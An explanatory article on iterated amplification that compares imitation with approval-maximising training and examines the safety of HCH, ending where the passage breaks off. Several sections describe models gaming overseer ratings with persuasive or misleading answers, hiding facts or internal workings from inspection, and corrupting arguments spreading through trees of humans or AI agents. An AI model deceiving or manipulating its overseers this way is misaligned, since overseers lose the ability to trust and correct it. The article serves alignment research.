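# Iterated amplification: imitating the overseer or maximising the overseer's approval, and when each is safer

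## What is iterated amplification, and how do its two variants differ?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no human can perform or judge unaided. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in the second half of the 2010s, and colleagues at OpenAI and the non-profit research group Ought worked out much of the detail. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the human combines their answers. The AI then trains on the result, so it can help the human with harder questions in the next round.

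The team can teach the AI in two ways. In *imitative amplification*, the AI learns to give the same answer as the team. In *approval-based amplification*, it learns to give answers that the team rates highly. Early accounts of the method often didn't specify which variant they were describing. The choice matters for safety because the first AI's target is a human's answer, while the second's is whatever will earn a human's approval.

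### The missing training signal

Every machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and a human can supply the right label for a photograph or watch a car and say whether it drove well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described other tasks that are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs or take in enough of the evidence to grade someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is far too slow for training, since it may take ten years to find out whether a transit plan works.

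The usual workaround is to use a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system optimises it hard. The system can then score higher by keeping up fraudulent appearances, or by manipulating users into giving high ratings, than by helping anyone.

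Iterated amplification builds a training signal from small judgements that humans can make reliably. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that humans can identify the parts of a task even when they cannot do the whole task, and that they can do very small instances of it. For example, someone asked to defend a network of servers and routers could consider attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers separately, and then consider how the two might interact. The smallest tasks in this breakdown would be ones like deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

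### One round, step by step

Writing on iterated amplification relies on four terms. The *overseer* is the human who produces the training signal, usually with help from copies of the current model. *Decomposition* is the way the overseer splits a question into subquestions and combines the answers. *Amplification* means letting the overseer answer a question by putting subquestions to copies of the model. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes this team of overseer and copies as Amp(M), where M is the model. *Distillation* means training a single fast model on the signal from this slow team.

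*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the parts with a school mathematics problem, which is to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. Suppose M can already do single steps of algebra but tends to get the whole problem wrong. The round then runs as follows.

1. The overseer asks one copy of M to write f as a polynomial. The copy returns 3x³ + x² − 2x.
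2. The overseer hands that polynomial to a second copy and asks for its derivative. The copy returns 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. The overseer asks a third copy for the value of this expression at x = 1. The copy returns 9.
4. The overseer gives 9 as the answer to the original question.
5. M trains on the question paired with the answer 9.

The first four steps are amplification and the fifth is distillation. The fifth step doesn't use the intermediate results, so M has to learn its own method for getting from the question to the 9, which may be nothing like the overseer's. After training on enough problems of this kind, M can answer them in a single call.

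In the next round, the overseer can use that single call to help answer a larger question, such as the equation of the line that touches f at x = 1. The overseer asks one copy for the value of f there (2), another for the derivative there (9, now one call instead of three), and a third for the line through that point with that slope, which is y = 9x − 7. With distillation, only one level of the tree has to be run at a time. Otherwise, a question that splits into three at each of ten levels would require answering 59,049 questions at the bottom level.

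Christiano and colleagues describe a process that can start with a model, M, that answers at random. At first, M gives the overseer no useful help, so the overseer can answer only the simplest questions. M learns to copy those answers and becomes a slightly useful assistant, which lets the overseer answer slightly harder questions. For the rest of training, M learns from the overseer's answers, which keep improving as M does. The overseer and the copies of M don't have to work together efficiently. Even if ten copies under human direction do only ten per cent better than one copy alone, M can still learn from their answers.

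Christiano designed the method for tasks whose answers can't simply be looked up, unlike the mathematics problem. In the transit example, the overseer compares two designs for a city by asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what risks each carries. To combine the answers, the overseer must decide how much money a shorter wait is worth and which risks the city should accept. M is supposed to learn these values from how the overseer combines the answers, rather than from a reward function, while it learns about transit systems.

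A human cannot direct all of the many thousands of rounds that training requires, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict the overseer's decisions (which subquestion to ask next, what to conclude at the end) and had it run most of the rounds. Hubinger allows a simpler arrangement in which M itself takes the human's place a fixed share of the time.

### Two objectives for the same team

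Imitative amplification sets M the following goal, averaged over a large stock of questions Q:

minimise D( M(Q), Amp(M)(Q) )

Here M(Q) is the model's own answer, Amp(M)(Q) is the answer of the overseer with copies of the model, and D is some measure of the distance between the two. Approval-based amplification replaces the distance with a rating:

maximise Amp(M)( "How good is M(Q) as an answer to Q?" )

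The first objective is to answer as the team would, and the second is to give the answer the team would score highest. William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), wrote the rating in this form in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, as one more question for the amplified model. In both variants, the developers hold Amp(M) fixed while they adjust M, then rebuild Amp(M) with the improved M.

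The imitative objective calls for *supervised learning*, in which developers give a model inputs with the correct outputs and adjust its parameters until those outputs become probable. In a comment under Saunders's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a simple way to do this, in which the amplified model answers many questions and M is trained on the resulting question-answer pairs. For a language model, D is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that M assigns to the amplified model's answer. It is zero when M assigns that answer a probability of 1 and grows as the answer becomes less likely. If training could reduce D to zero on every possible question, the process would converge on an unlimited tree of humans consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH.

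In the derivative problem, the human overseer chose three subquestions, read the replies and stated an answer, and that answer is the training data.

In approval-based amplification, M first answers the same problem twice on its own. Suppose it returns 9 on one attempt and 11 on the other, where it dropped the −2. The overseer then has to choose the better answer, and may ask copies of M for help. Repeating the derivation would settle the matter, but an easier check uses no calculus. The overseer asks one copy for f(1.01) and gets 2.091003, asks another for f(0.99) and gets 1.910997, and has a third divide the difference by 0.02. The result is 9.0003, so the overseer picks 9. The question, the two answers and the choice between them go into the training data. The overseer doesn't demonstrate how to solve the problem, and need not know how to differentiate a polynomial.

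Training on such choices calls for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. Christiano had worked on learning from comparisons before. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from their judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Amplification adds assistants to help the judge make these comparisons.

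Saunders used a standard method called REINFORCE, which multiplies the rating of a sampled answer X by the gradient of log p(X), the direction that moves the parameters to make X more likely. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the rating first, so that only better-than-expected answers become more likely. If the chosen answer, 9, scores 1 and the rejected answer, 11, scores 0, the baseline can be their average, 0.5. The update then multiplies the gradient for 9 by +0.5, making it more likely, and the gradient for 11 by −0.5, making it less likely.

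A demonstration shows M what to output, whereas a comparison only ranks answers M has already produced. If M produced 7 and 11, the overseer could reject both, but M still wouldn't learn that the answer is 9. With comparisons, M has to find good answers by exploring before training can reinforce them. William_S considered this an advantage of imitation when human data already give the model a good start, because the model can then skip the exploration.

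### Rewards that stop after one step

Approval-based amplification uses a narrower form of reinforcement learning than the kind reputed to produce systems that scheme towards distant payoffs. M gives an answer, the overseer rates it, and the episode ends. The objective gives an answer no credit for its effect on later questions or later rounds of training. This is a *one-step reward*, and training of this kind is *myopic*. In chess, by contrast, an early move gets its value from a win forty moves later, and the learning algorithm has to work out which moves deserve the credit.

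In a comment on Saunders's post, Shah asked why anyone would want reinforcement learning for a problem with a single step. Christiano replied that a language model still has to produce its answer one word at a time, so the algorithm needs REINFORCE and a baseline anyway. The unfinished answer is like a position in a game and each new word is like a move, with no reward until the last move, which receives the overseer's rating. Christiano was also happy to call the problem "contextual bandits", the standard term for a setting in which a learner sees a situation, makes one choice and is rewarded for that choice alone. A more recent related method is MONA, which David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025). In MONA, the system also receives a reward at each step for how sensible its action looks to humans in the long term.

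### Splitting the work or splitting the judgement

In both variants, the overseer breaks the work into subquestions. With imitation, the overseer uses them to produce the answer. With approval, M produces the answer in one step, by whatever internal means it has, and the overseer then uses subquestions to judge it.

Ought ran experiments of both kinds with human participants in place of the AI, and its *What we do and why* (2019) shows one exercise in both forms. In the first, called factored generation, a participant gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?", breaks it into parts, delegates them and returns a list of nouns. In the second, called factored evaluation, the participant gets two candidate answers to the same question, "dog" and "cat", and has to say which is better. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, said that breaking down the task corresponds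 to amplification with imitation as the distillation step, and that breaking down the evaluation corresponds to amplification with reinforcement learning.

The copies of M that answer subquestions come from the same training process as the M that answers the main question. The overseer therefore consults models trained to imitate earlier overseers in the imitative variant, and models trained to maximise earlier overseers' approval in the approval-based variant.

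A single system can also combine imitation and approval. Saunders sketched one for Atari video games in which M learns by approval to name a good action in a given state, and learns by imitation to answer how good a given action is. Answering the second question requires a subquestion about what would be most useful to know about the action's consequences, which M could also learn to answer by approval. Saunders was most optimistic about such combinations for getting tasks done, but still found the purely imitative version useful for reasoning about whether a system is aligned.

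### From Christiano's first proposals to Ought's change of course

The distinction between imitation and approval predates iterated amplification. In an early post preserved on Arbital, Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which take the action their user would most approve of, and "imitation learners", which take the action their user would tell them to take. Both serve the user's short-term wishes rather than pursuing a distant goal of their own. On their own, both are limited by what the user can judge or advise, and amplification is a way to raise that limit.

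Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first experiments in October 2018. Working at OpenAI, they tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the overseer. They used only supervised learning, but listed this as one of their simplifications. They suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified team and train the model to maximise it.

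Two related proposals date from 2018. Recursive reward modelling, from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, trains agents by reinforcement learning on a reward function learned from a user's feedback, and earlier agents help the user evaluate later ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. Answers to subquestions therefore come from systems arguing for a side, whereas in amplification they come from independent copies of the model.

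In February 2019 Saunders named the variants Imitation-IA and RL-IA, and admitted to thinking of the imitative one by default. Christiano replied that his own descriptions of the scheme usually used reinforcement learning for the distillation step. The later "move to approval" was therefore a smaller change for Christiano than it appears from the 2018 paper. Ought did change course in March 2019, when it stopped asking participants to break down tasks and had them break down the evaluation of answers instead, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Looking back on an earlier presentation of the idea, Stuhlmüller wrote that imitation is easier to explain but that "ultimately you probably need RL to be competitive".

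## Why might imitation be safer by default?

In 2020, while Christiano and Ought were leaning towards approval, Evan Hubinger argued that researchers should try imitative amplification first. Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on the theory of amplification with Christiano at OpenAI. He compared what each kind of training would produce if it succeeded completely. Imitation would produce a copy of a large group of humans consulting one another, whereas training for approval would produce a system that picks its answers for their effect on a human judge, and nobody knows what those answers would look like.

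### Judging an objective by its best possible score

Hubinger divides the problem of building safe AI in two. *Outer alignment* is about whether we would like a model that pursued the objective its developers wrote down. *Inner alignment* is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. The case for imitation is mainly about outer alignment.

An objective is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model with the lowest loss of all possible models is at least trying to do what we want. A single bad model among these is enough for the objective to fail, because the loss does not favour the others over it.

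The words "at least trying" allow for honest mistakes. When a reader asked why those words were needed, Hubinger replied that a perfect copy of a group of humans would make the same mistakes as the humans but should still count as aligned.

Hubinger considers whether models with a perfect score would be aligned, even though no real training run reaches one, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure hard. An objective can work well for today's models and fail for stronger ones, which find high-scoring behaviour that today's models can't reach. Developers who test only today's models won't see the failure coming. If they know that the very best scorers are aligned, they have some assurance about what harder optimisation will produce.

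Alignment at the optimum gives only partial assurance. Hubinger thought it almost entirely ruled out two of the four ways a measure can fail in a standard list. One is that the link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values, and the other is that raising the measure does not advance the goal. The remaining two can still occur before training reaches the optimum. A model may do well on the measure partly by luck or by pursuing a rough substitute for the goal, or it may deliberately score well in training while pursuing something else.

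Hubinger also had a practical reason to study objectives separately from the models trained on them, because objectives stay in use longer than model designs. Researchers still train networks to classify images, but they soon replaced the plain convolutional networks they first used.

A commenter called Ofer objected that no objective could meet the definition if the loss depends only on a model's answers. For any best-scoring model, one can imagine another that gives identical answers but first hacks the computer it runs on, and both would score the same. Hubinger responded by counting every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output, so that the hacking model's output differs from the harmless one's. Later in 2020, Hubinger restated the definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which specifies the limit of perfect training and infinite data.

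Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the approach of perfecting an objective and then getting an AI to care about nothing else. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Turner holds that each step of that plan contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Imitative amplification avoids some of the difficulty because its objective refers to what people do, so developers never have to write down what people want. However, they still have to get a model that really is imitating people.

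### Three rounds of imitation

We can find the optimum of each variant by following a few rounds of training and assuming that each round succeeds perfectly. Let H[M] be the overseer with copies of M to consult, the same team as Amp(M), and let M₀ be the model before any training. In imitative amplification, each new model gives the same answers as the team it trained on.

- M₁ = H[M₀], so M₁ answers as a human who consults M₀ would.
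- M₂ = H[M₁] = H[H[M₀]], so M₂ answers as a human would who consults humans who consult M₀.
- M₃ = H[M₂] = H[H[H[M₀]]], which adds one more layer of humans at the top.

If every human asks three subquestions, M₃ gives the answer that 13 humans would reach together, with one at the top, three below and nine below those. M₀ answers the 27 questions at the bottom. Each round moves M₀ one level further down. The humans answer easy questions without help, so if a problem breaks down into easy questions within three levels, nobody in M₃'s tree asks M₀ anything, and M₃'s answer would be the same even if M₀ answered at random.

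If the rounds continue forever, a further round changes nothing, and M = H[M]. This *fixed point* of the amplification step is HCH, Christiano's unlimited tree of humans. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The developers would also have to keep adding questions to the training data as they went, but they could give some questions more weight than others, since a perfect copy gets the best possible score under any weighting.

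In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger said another attraction of this limit is that developers don't need to settle what is good before they start training. They can train a model to do what the tree of humans would do, and leave the humans in the tree to work out the philosophy.

### Three rounds of approval

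In approval-based amplification, each new model gives whichever answer the team would rate highest.

- M₁ gives the answer that a human who consults M₀ would rate highest.
- M₂ gives the answer that a human who consults M₁ would rate highest. This human's advice therefore comes from a model that maximises the approval of another human.
- M₃ gives the answer that a human who consults M₂ would rate highest. M₂'s advice is whatever a human advised by M₁ would approve of most, and M₁'s advice is whatever a human advised by M₀ would approve of most.

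From M₃ down, the tree alternates between models that maximise approval and humans who give it. Hubinger pointed out that endless rounds would not lead to the answers that HCH approves of most. Humans in HCH get their advice from other humans, whereas every human in this tree gets advice from approval-maximising models. Showing that the tree is safe would require analysing a great many such models, each maximising approval from a different part of the tree. Hubinger judged that a guarantee of outer alignment for it "seems quite difficult".

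The lower levels of the tree are especially vulnerable because M₁ was trained to maximise the approval of a human whose only help was the untrained M₀. If M₂'s judge asks M₁ a question whose answer that human couldn't check, M₁ gives the answer that would look best to that human, while an imitative M₁ would give the answer that human would write. Either answer may be wrong, but approval training has also selected its answer for looking right.

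Using the two methods in sequence could bring developers closer to the limit one might have expected. They would first train a model by imitation to approximate HCH, then use that trained model as the judge for reinforcement learning. Only the model at the top would maximise approval, with only imitated humans beneath it. Hubinger listed this as a separate scheme with its own safety properties.

### Where the pressure to persuade comes from

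An invented example shows how the two objectives treat a persuasive answer. An overseer asks which of two transit designs a city should build. With help, the overseer would give answer A, which sets out the costs and risks of both designs. Answer B leaves out a risk and relies on arguments that this overseer happens to find convincing. The overseer would rate A at 7 out of 10 and B at 8. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that M assigns to A.

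| How M answers | Imitation loss (lower is better) | Average rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| always A | 0 | 7.00 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.11 | 7.10 |
| A 45% of the time, B 55% | 0.80 | 7.55 |
| always B | infinite | 8.00 |

Every step towards B worsens the score under imitation but improves it under approval, where the best possible model always answers B. This happens if the overseer rates one misleading answer above the honest one and M comes across it, even if M has no hidden plan and no interest in the city's transport.

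The numbers would be the same if B were a better answer that the overseer hadn't thought of, so imitation would train M away from that too. Hubinger grants that approval-maximising models might produce ideas and arguments that no human would have come up with, which could make them more capable than HCH. They might also produce ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless. Hubinger warns that if the flaws take a long time to show, approval-based amplification could look like the better method for a while when it isn't.

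In HCH, humans choose every subquestion and write every answer. Developers can select, train and instruct these people. Hubinger hopes that all the *optimization power*, the capacity to search out ways of achieving a goal, then comes from people whose conduct the developers can influence. This doesn't guarantee that the whole tree would behave well, but its parts are at least familiar. The approval tree contains unfamiliar optimisers, each with an incentive to persuade the humans beneath it in the tree, whose approval it maximises. Hubinger thought it extremely likely that these optimisers could game human approval, because people already do this to one another all the time. Experiments on language models have since produced examples.

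### Having the overseer rate closeness

Overseers could turn approval back into imitation by rating M's answers only on similarity to their own. The overseer would write an answer first, with the usual help from copies of M, then rate how close M's answer was to it. The highest-rated answer would be the overseer's own, so M₁ would equal H[M₀]. Later rounds would proceed as in imitation, and the limit would be HCH. Hubinger accepts that this is possible in principle.

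Hubinger doubted that it would work with real people, because they read M's answer before rating it. In the transit example, suppose the overseer has written "Build the tram, because it costs less." M answers: "Build the tunnel. Cost matters most, as you say, and over forty years the tunnel is cheaper." An overseer who finds this convincing may decide that M's answer is what they really meant, and rate it as very close. M can therefore still raise its score through persuasion, by changing the overseer's mind about what counts as close.

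Hubinger contrasted this with a *counterfactual oracle*, a proposed AI that receives its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't earn reward by influencing readers. An overseer who rates closeness has to read the answer and so could be influenced by it.

Ordinary imitation avoids the problem by scoring M with a formula based on the probability that M gave to the overseer's answer. The overseer never has to see M's answer, and M can't raise its score by writing something persuasive. But the formula is crude and can penalise a good paraphrase as if it were a mistake. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger was also unsure whether it would give M enough information to learn efficiently.

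This crudeness is one reason someone might want a human to rate closeness after all. Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers systems that can't copy their demonstrator exactly, so the result depends on which approximation they settle for. One remedy is to have them maximise a rater's score for how well their actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano called this kind of fallback sensible, and the only one researchers really understood at the time, but still wanted to repair direct imitation in a way that avoided the problems of maximisation.

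Rating closeness also loses much of the appeal of approval. The overseer has to write a full answer to every question before rating anything, so rating closeness doesn't help on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't produce one.

### What an imitator won't do on purpose

Christiano has given a simpler reason to think imitation is safer, which doesn't depend on infinite trees. A model that imitates a demonstrator won't deliberately do things that the demonstrator wouldn't do. A model trained on human ratings may find creative ways to get a high rating, and some of these may be harmful. In the transit example, an imitator might leave out a risk because the overseer would have overlooked it, but not in order to get a higher rating.

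Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) considers the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now the standard method of training language models on human ratings, is less safe than imitation. The essay calls this claim "probably false" for models of equal usefulness. Christiano was uncertain, suspected that the differences were small, and thought that settling the question would take experiments.

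Christiano compares imitators with approval-maximisers that are equally useful, and this condition matters a great deal. If developers train the same model on the same questions, the imitator would be less inventive and therefore less dangerous, but it may also be less useful. Developers would then have to make up the difference some other way, perhaps with a larger model, and Christiano's comparison includes any risks that come with that.

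The simple argument also depends on the trained model actually imitating the overseer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger illustrated how training can go wrong with a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. In training, heading for the exit and heading for the arrow look identical. When the developers move the model to larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else, it may skilfully navigate to the arrow instead of the exit. Similarly, a model could match the overseer on every training question and do something else on a new one.

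*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that imitating human decisions is especially likely to create this kind of problem. People make decisions by planning, so a model that copies their decisions well has presumably learned something like planning too. That makes the model an optimiser, and as in the maze, the training data may not determine what it optimises for. The claim that HCH contains only human choices applies to a perfect copy, but real training produces imperfect ones.

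This problem also affects approval-based training, and Hubinger thought approval might make it worse. Approval directly rewards M for fooling the overseer, which could make M more prone to deception in general and more likely to hide facts when the overseer inspects it. If the inspection covers M's internal workings, M might learn to obscure those too. But Hubinger also thought approval training might make M a more informative assistant, which could help the overseer inspect models more thoroughly.

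For both variants, Hubinger wanted the overseer to check that M is myopic, meaning that it doesn't optimise for the later effects of its answers. Without this property, even an imitator could cause trouble, because the humans whose answers M has to predict also consult M. A model that optimised for its future scores might give them simpler and less useful advice to make their answers easier to predict.

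### The argument still owed for approval

Hubinger's argument shows that nobody knows what the optimum of approval-based amplification looks like, but not that the optimum is bad. Some of the method's developers thought it might be fine. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has questioned Christiano's proposals in detail, discussed this by email with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders in September 2019. Dai reported afterwards that Saunders, "and presumably Paul [Christiano]", believed that approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned, though Dai didn't understand why. Saunders had said there was still "an IOU pending" for a fuller argument.

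Christiano's earlier writing contains one reason for optimism. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. It is also something they wouldn't do themselves, so imitation and approval both give some protection against the worst outcomes, even when the system's picture of its user is poor. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes a related intuition from Christiano's work, that such agents wouldn't lie to their supervisors because their supervisors wouldn't want them to. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the method.)

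This intuition is about what supervisors want, but the training signal depends on what they notice, so a supervisor who doesn't want to be lied to will still give a high rating to an undetected lie. The optimum is safe only if the overseer can detect every misleading answer it could find, however long M searched.

Dai argued in a comment on Saunders's 2019 post that if the amplified overseer has any exploitable weakness, long enough training will eventually sample an answer that exploits it. The overseer will rate that answer highly, and training will then make it more likely. William_S agreed, added that imitation can have the same problem, and said that the plan was to make the overseer robust, offering two hopes for doing so.

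One hope is that the overseer could use more computing power to evaluate each successive answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of fooling the overseer. After a million answers, the chance that it has been fooled at least once is about 63 per cent. If the chance for each answer instead falls with the square of the number of answers so far, to a quarter of its starting value for the second answer and a ninth for the third, the total chance stays below two in a million however many answers M tries. This works only if, for every misleading answer, there is some level of computing power beyond which every overseer would reject it.

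The other hope is that the overseer could be very strict, rejecting many answers that are probably good rather than risk accepting a bad one. M would then lose some of the useful ideas that approval was supposed to let it find. William_S put both hopes "in the IOU status" and suggested that Christiano might have a better way of describing the picture.

### Using imitation as far as it goes

Saunders gave a more limited endorsement of imitation than Hubinger did. Some problems can be decomposed and solved without *search*, meaning that nobody in the tree has to generate many candidate answers and pick the highest-rated one. For those problems, Saunders believed imitative amplification is more likely to be safe by default than approval-based amplification or debate. Saunders would therefore use imitation as much as possible, and approval only where necessary.

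The derivative problem, as the overseer solved it for imitation, meets this condition because the overseer never compared rival answers. A request for the most persuasive speech in favour of the tram might not meet it. If the overseer answers by having copies of M write a thousand speeches and rate them all, the highest-rated speech has gone through the same kind of selection as an answer trained for approval. M will learn to reproduce the result even if it imitates the overseer perfectly.

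Saunders thought imitation seemed safer overall, though less clearly than Hubinger had suggested. Imitation is only a truly separate method if the developers tell the humans not to search through arbitrary text for whatever earns the most approval. Writing such instructions while keeping the system highly capable might take a lot more work. In the 2019 emails, Saunders likewise leaned towards using imitation where possible, but expected some tasks to be much easier with approval.

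## Is a tree of imitated humans itself safe?

Hubinger's case for imitation assumes that HCH, the unlimited tree of humans, is safe, and that real training can produce a model close enough to HCH to be safe as well. He was fairly confident about the tree, which he called "just a bunch of humans", and much less confident about the training. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### A group can do what no member would choose

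One reader of Hubinger's 2020 post replied that human society is also made up of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Suppose a city asks HCH how to save money on buses. The human at the top asks three people which routes lose the most money, how to word a notice closing them, and when to post it. Each gives an honest, careful answer, but nobody asks who rides those buses, and the city ends bus service to its hospital.

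Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand it, so they can't order the food they like. Similarly, good people who operate the parts of a machine they don't understand can't make the machine good.

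Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that takes real calculus to understand. He considered whether it could be invented by workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and are then gone. He could see only one way for any number of them to do it. They would have to carry out, step by step, a larger intelligent program that none of them understood and that wouldn't share their values. The workers get only a day because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each took someone a month. Yudkowsky did think a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

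Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the critique, agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation, and that "then we're back to square one". But he thought systems become harmful only because of specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. That leaves open whether people can split up hard problems without adding such pressures, and Christiano proposed testing this on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

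Hubinger qualified his own claim similarly, saying that HCH's safety depends heavily on the humans in it and could be lost to "memetic selection", in which ideas prevail because they spread well.

### An argument that corrupts one human and spreads

Christiano distinguished two ways a trustworthy person might fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined being struck, one day in a million, by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Extra copies protect against this kind of failure. If three copies vote and their failures are independent, a majority will fail on about three days in a trillion. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the project will also persuade the others, however many there are. Christiano called this an *attack*.

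Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, says an attack could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or an input that fools humans the way doctored images fool image classifiers. The attack could arrive with the original question, or someone in the tree could stumble on it. A human who reads a corrupting answer can pass the corruption up to the human above and down to everyone they consult afterwards.

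Larger trees are more likely to contain a human who finds a corrupting argument. Suppose each human has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, and each asks three subquestions. A tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 humans, and the chance that at least one of them finds such an argument is about 8.5 per cent. With three more levels, the tree has 2.4 million humans and the chance is about 91 per cent. HCH has no size limit, so if such arguments exist, somebody in it will find one. Whether the argument then reaches the top depends on how many of the humans in between fall for it.

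Language models can pass ideas along in roughly this way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired up AI agents for short conversations and wiped their memories afterwards, so an idea could survive only if an agent wrote it into its own files. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly improve messages designed to spread. Some of the ideologies stayed largely intact through ten such conversations. Many others changed. For example, one message about the rights of AI systems became a vague pact to treat other minds as real. Harmful ideas spread less easily than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

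Developers could give the humans in HCH the same warning, and those humans have no files that could carry an idea from one question to the next. But the warning in the experiment was about self-propagating ideas, the same threat the agents then faced. It might be less effective against an argument that looks like ordinary advice.

### Overseers who see only a few words at a time

As a defence, Christiano proposed limiting what each human can read. Saunders called the usual overseer *high-bandwidth*. This person spends between fifteen minutes and a day on a task, reads as much of it as time allows, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Anything longer has to pass through the tree without any one human reading all of it, so different humans each look at a small piece.

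Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ possible seven-word phrases, so an overseer limited to the smaller set sees about two arbitrary words at a time, which leaves little room for a misleading philosophical argument. The developers could also check the overseer's response to every input in the smaller set. At a minute per input, a thousand people working normal hours could check 10⁸ inputs in less than a year, but checking 10³⁰ would be infeasible.

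After such a check, the developers could replace the human with a lookup table of the responses. Saunders used this as a test of what the method can do. If a huge collection of lookup tables couldn't perform some task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't either.

The drawback is that people know many things they can't put into words or split into pieces. Someone who sees only two words of a sentence at a time will translate it badly. Christiano thought such overseers could still recognise a picture of a cat, and tested the idea with a game in which two players argue about a picture in front of a judge. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and believed the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter responded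 with photographs of two people who look alike. Viewers can reliably tell them apart but can't say how, so they couldn't give the judge reasons.

The developers would also have to work out in advance how to split up every kind of task, and an obvious split can be unsafe. For example, the tree might split the question of what a user wants done into what the user's values are and which action best serves them. Saunders pointed out that this produces an action optimised for a rough model of the user, and that model may be wrong. A safer split would have to keep the user in control and able to correct mistakes. Researchers call this property *corrigibility* and haven't yet defined it precisely.

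Saunders concluded that in the low-bandwidth version of the method, the AI no longer learns to reason from humans. Instead, people have to work out explicit rules of reasoning, which the AI then learns. That gives up much of what made HCH attractive, since a vast collection of lookup tables is not familiar in the way a group of people is. Hubinger thought the method would need high-bandwidth overseers and doubted that low-bandwidth ones could do much. As Saunders read him, Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work. Hubinger's argument about familiar humans and Christiano's optimism are therefore reasons for confidence in two different trees.

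Commenters on Saunders's post suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth tree of limited size designs the low-bandwidth overseer. A tree of 10¹⁵ humans might avoid an attack that a tree of 10²⁰ would almost certainly run into. But if the smaller tree fell to an attack, it could hide the attack in its design and corrupt the people who inspected it.

### Making HCH safe by making it useless

Developers can always trade capability for safety, and low-bandwidth oversight is an extreme case of this. Another commenter on Hubinger's post observed that developers could make HCH perfectly safe by telling its humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. If so, saying that HCH is aligned means very little unless we also say how capable it is.

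Hubinger accepted the point and restated his claim. He thought that if developers give real people careful instructions, the resulting tree is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a particular set of humans and instructions, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level of capability might require.

Hubinger claimed only that HCH, the tree of imitated humans, is safe if its humans refuse to do things like running arbitrary computer programs. He treated the loss of capability from such rules as a separate matter, but it affects safety too, because developers who need a capable system will be tempted to relax whichever rule limits the tree's capability. That includes the rule against searching for answers the overseer would approve of, which keeps imitation distinct from maximising approval.

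### Cheating and neglect in teams of AI agents

Nobody can build HCH to see how it behaves, but two studies from November 2026 tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

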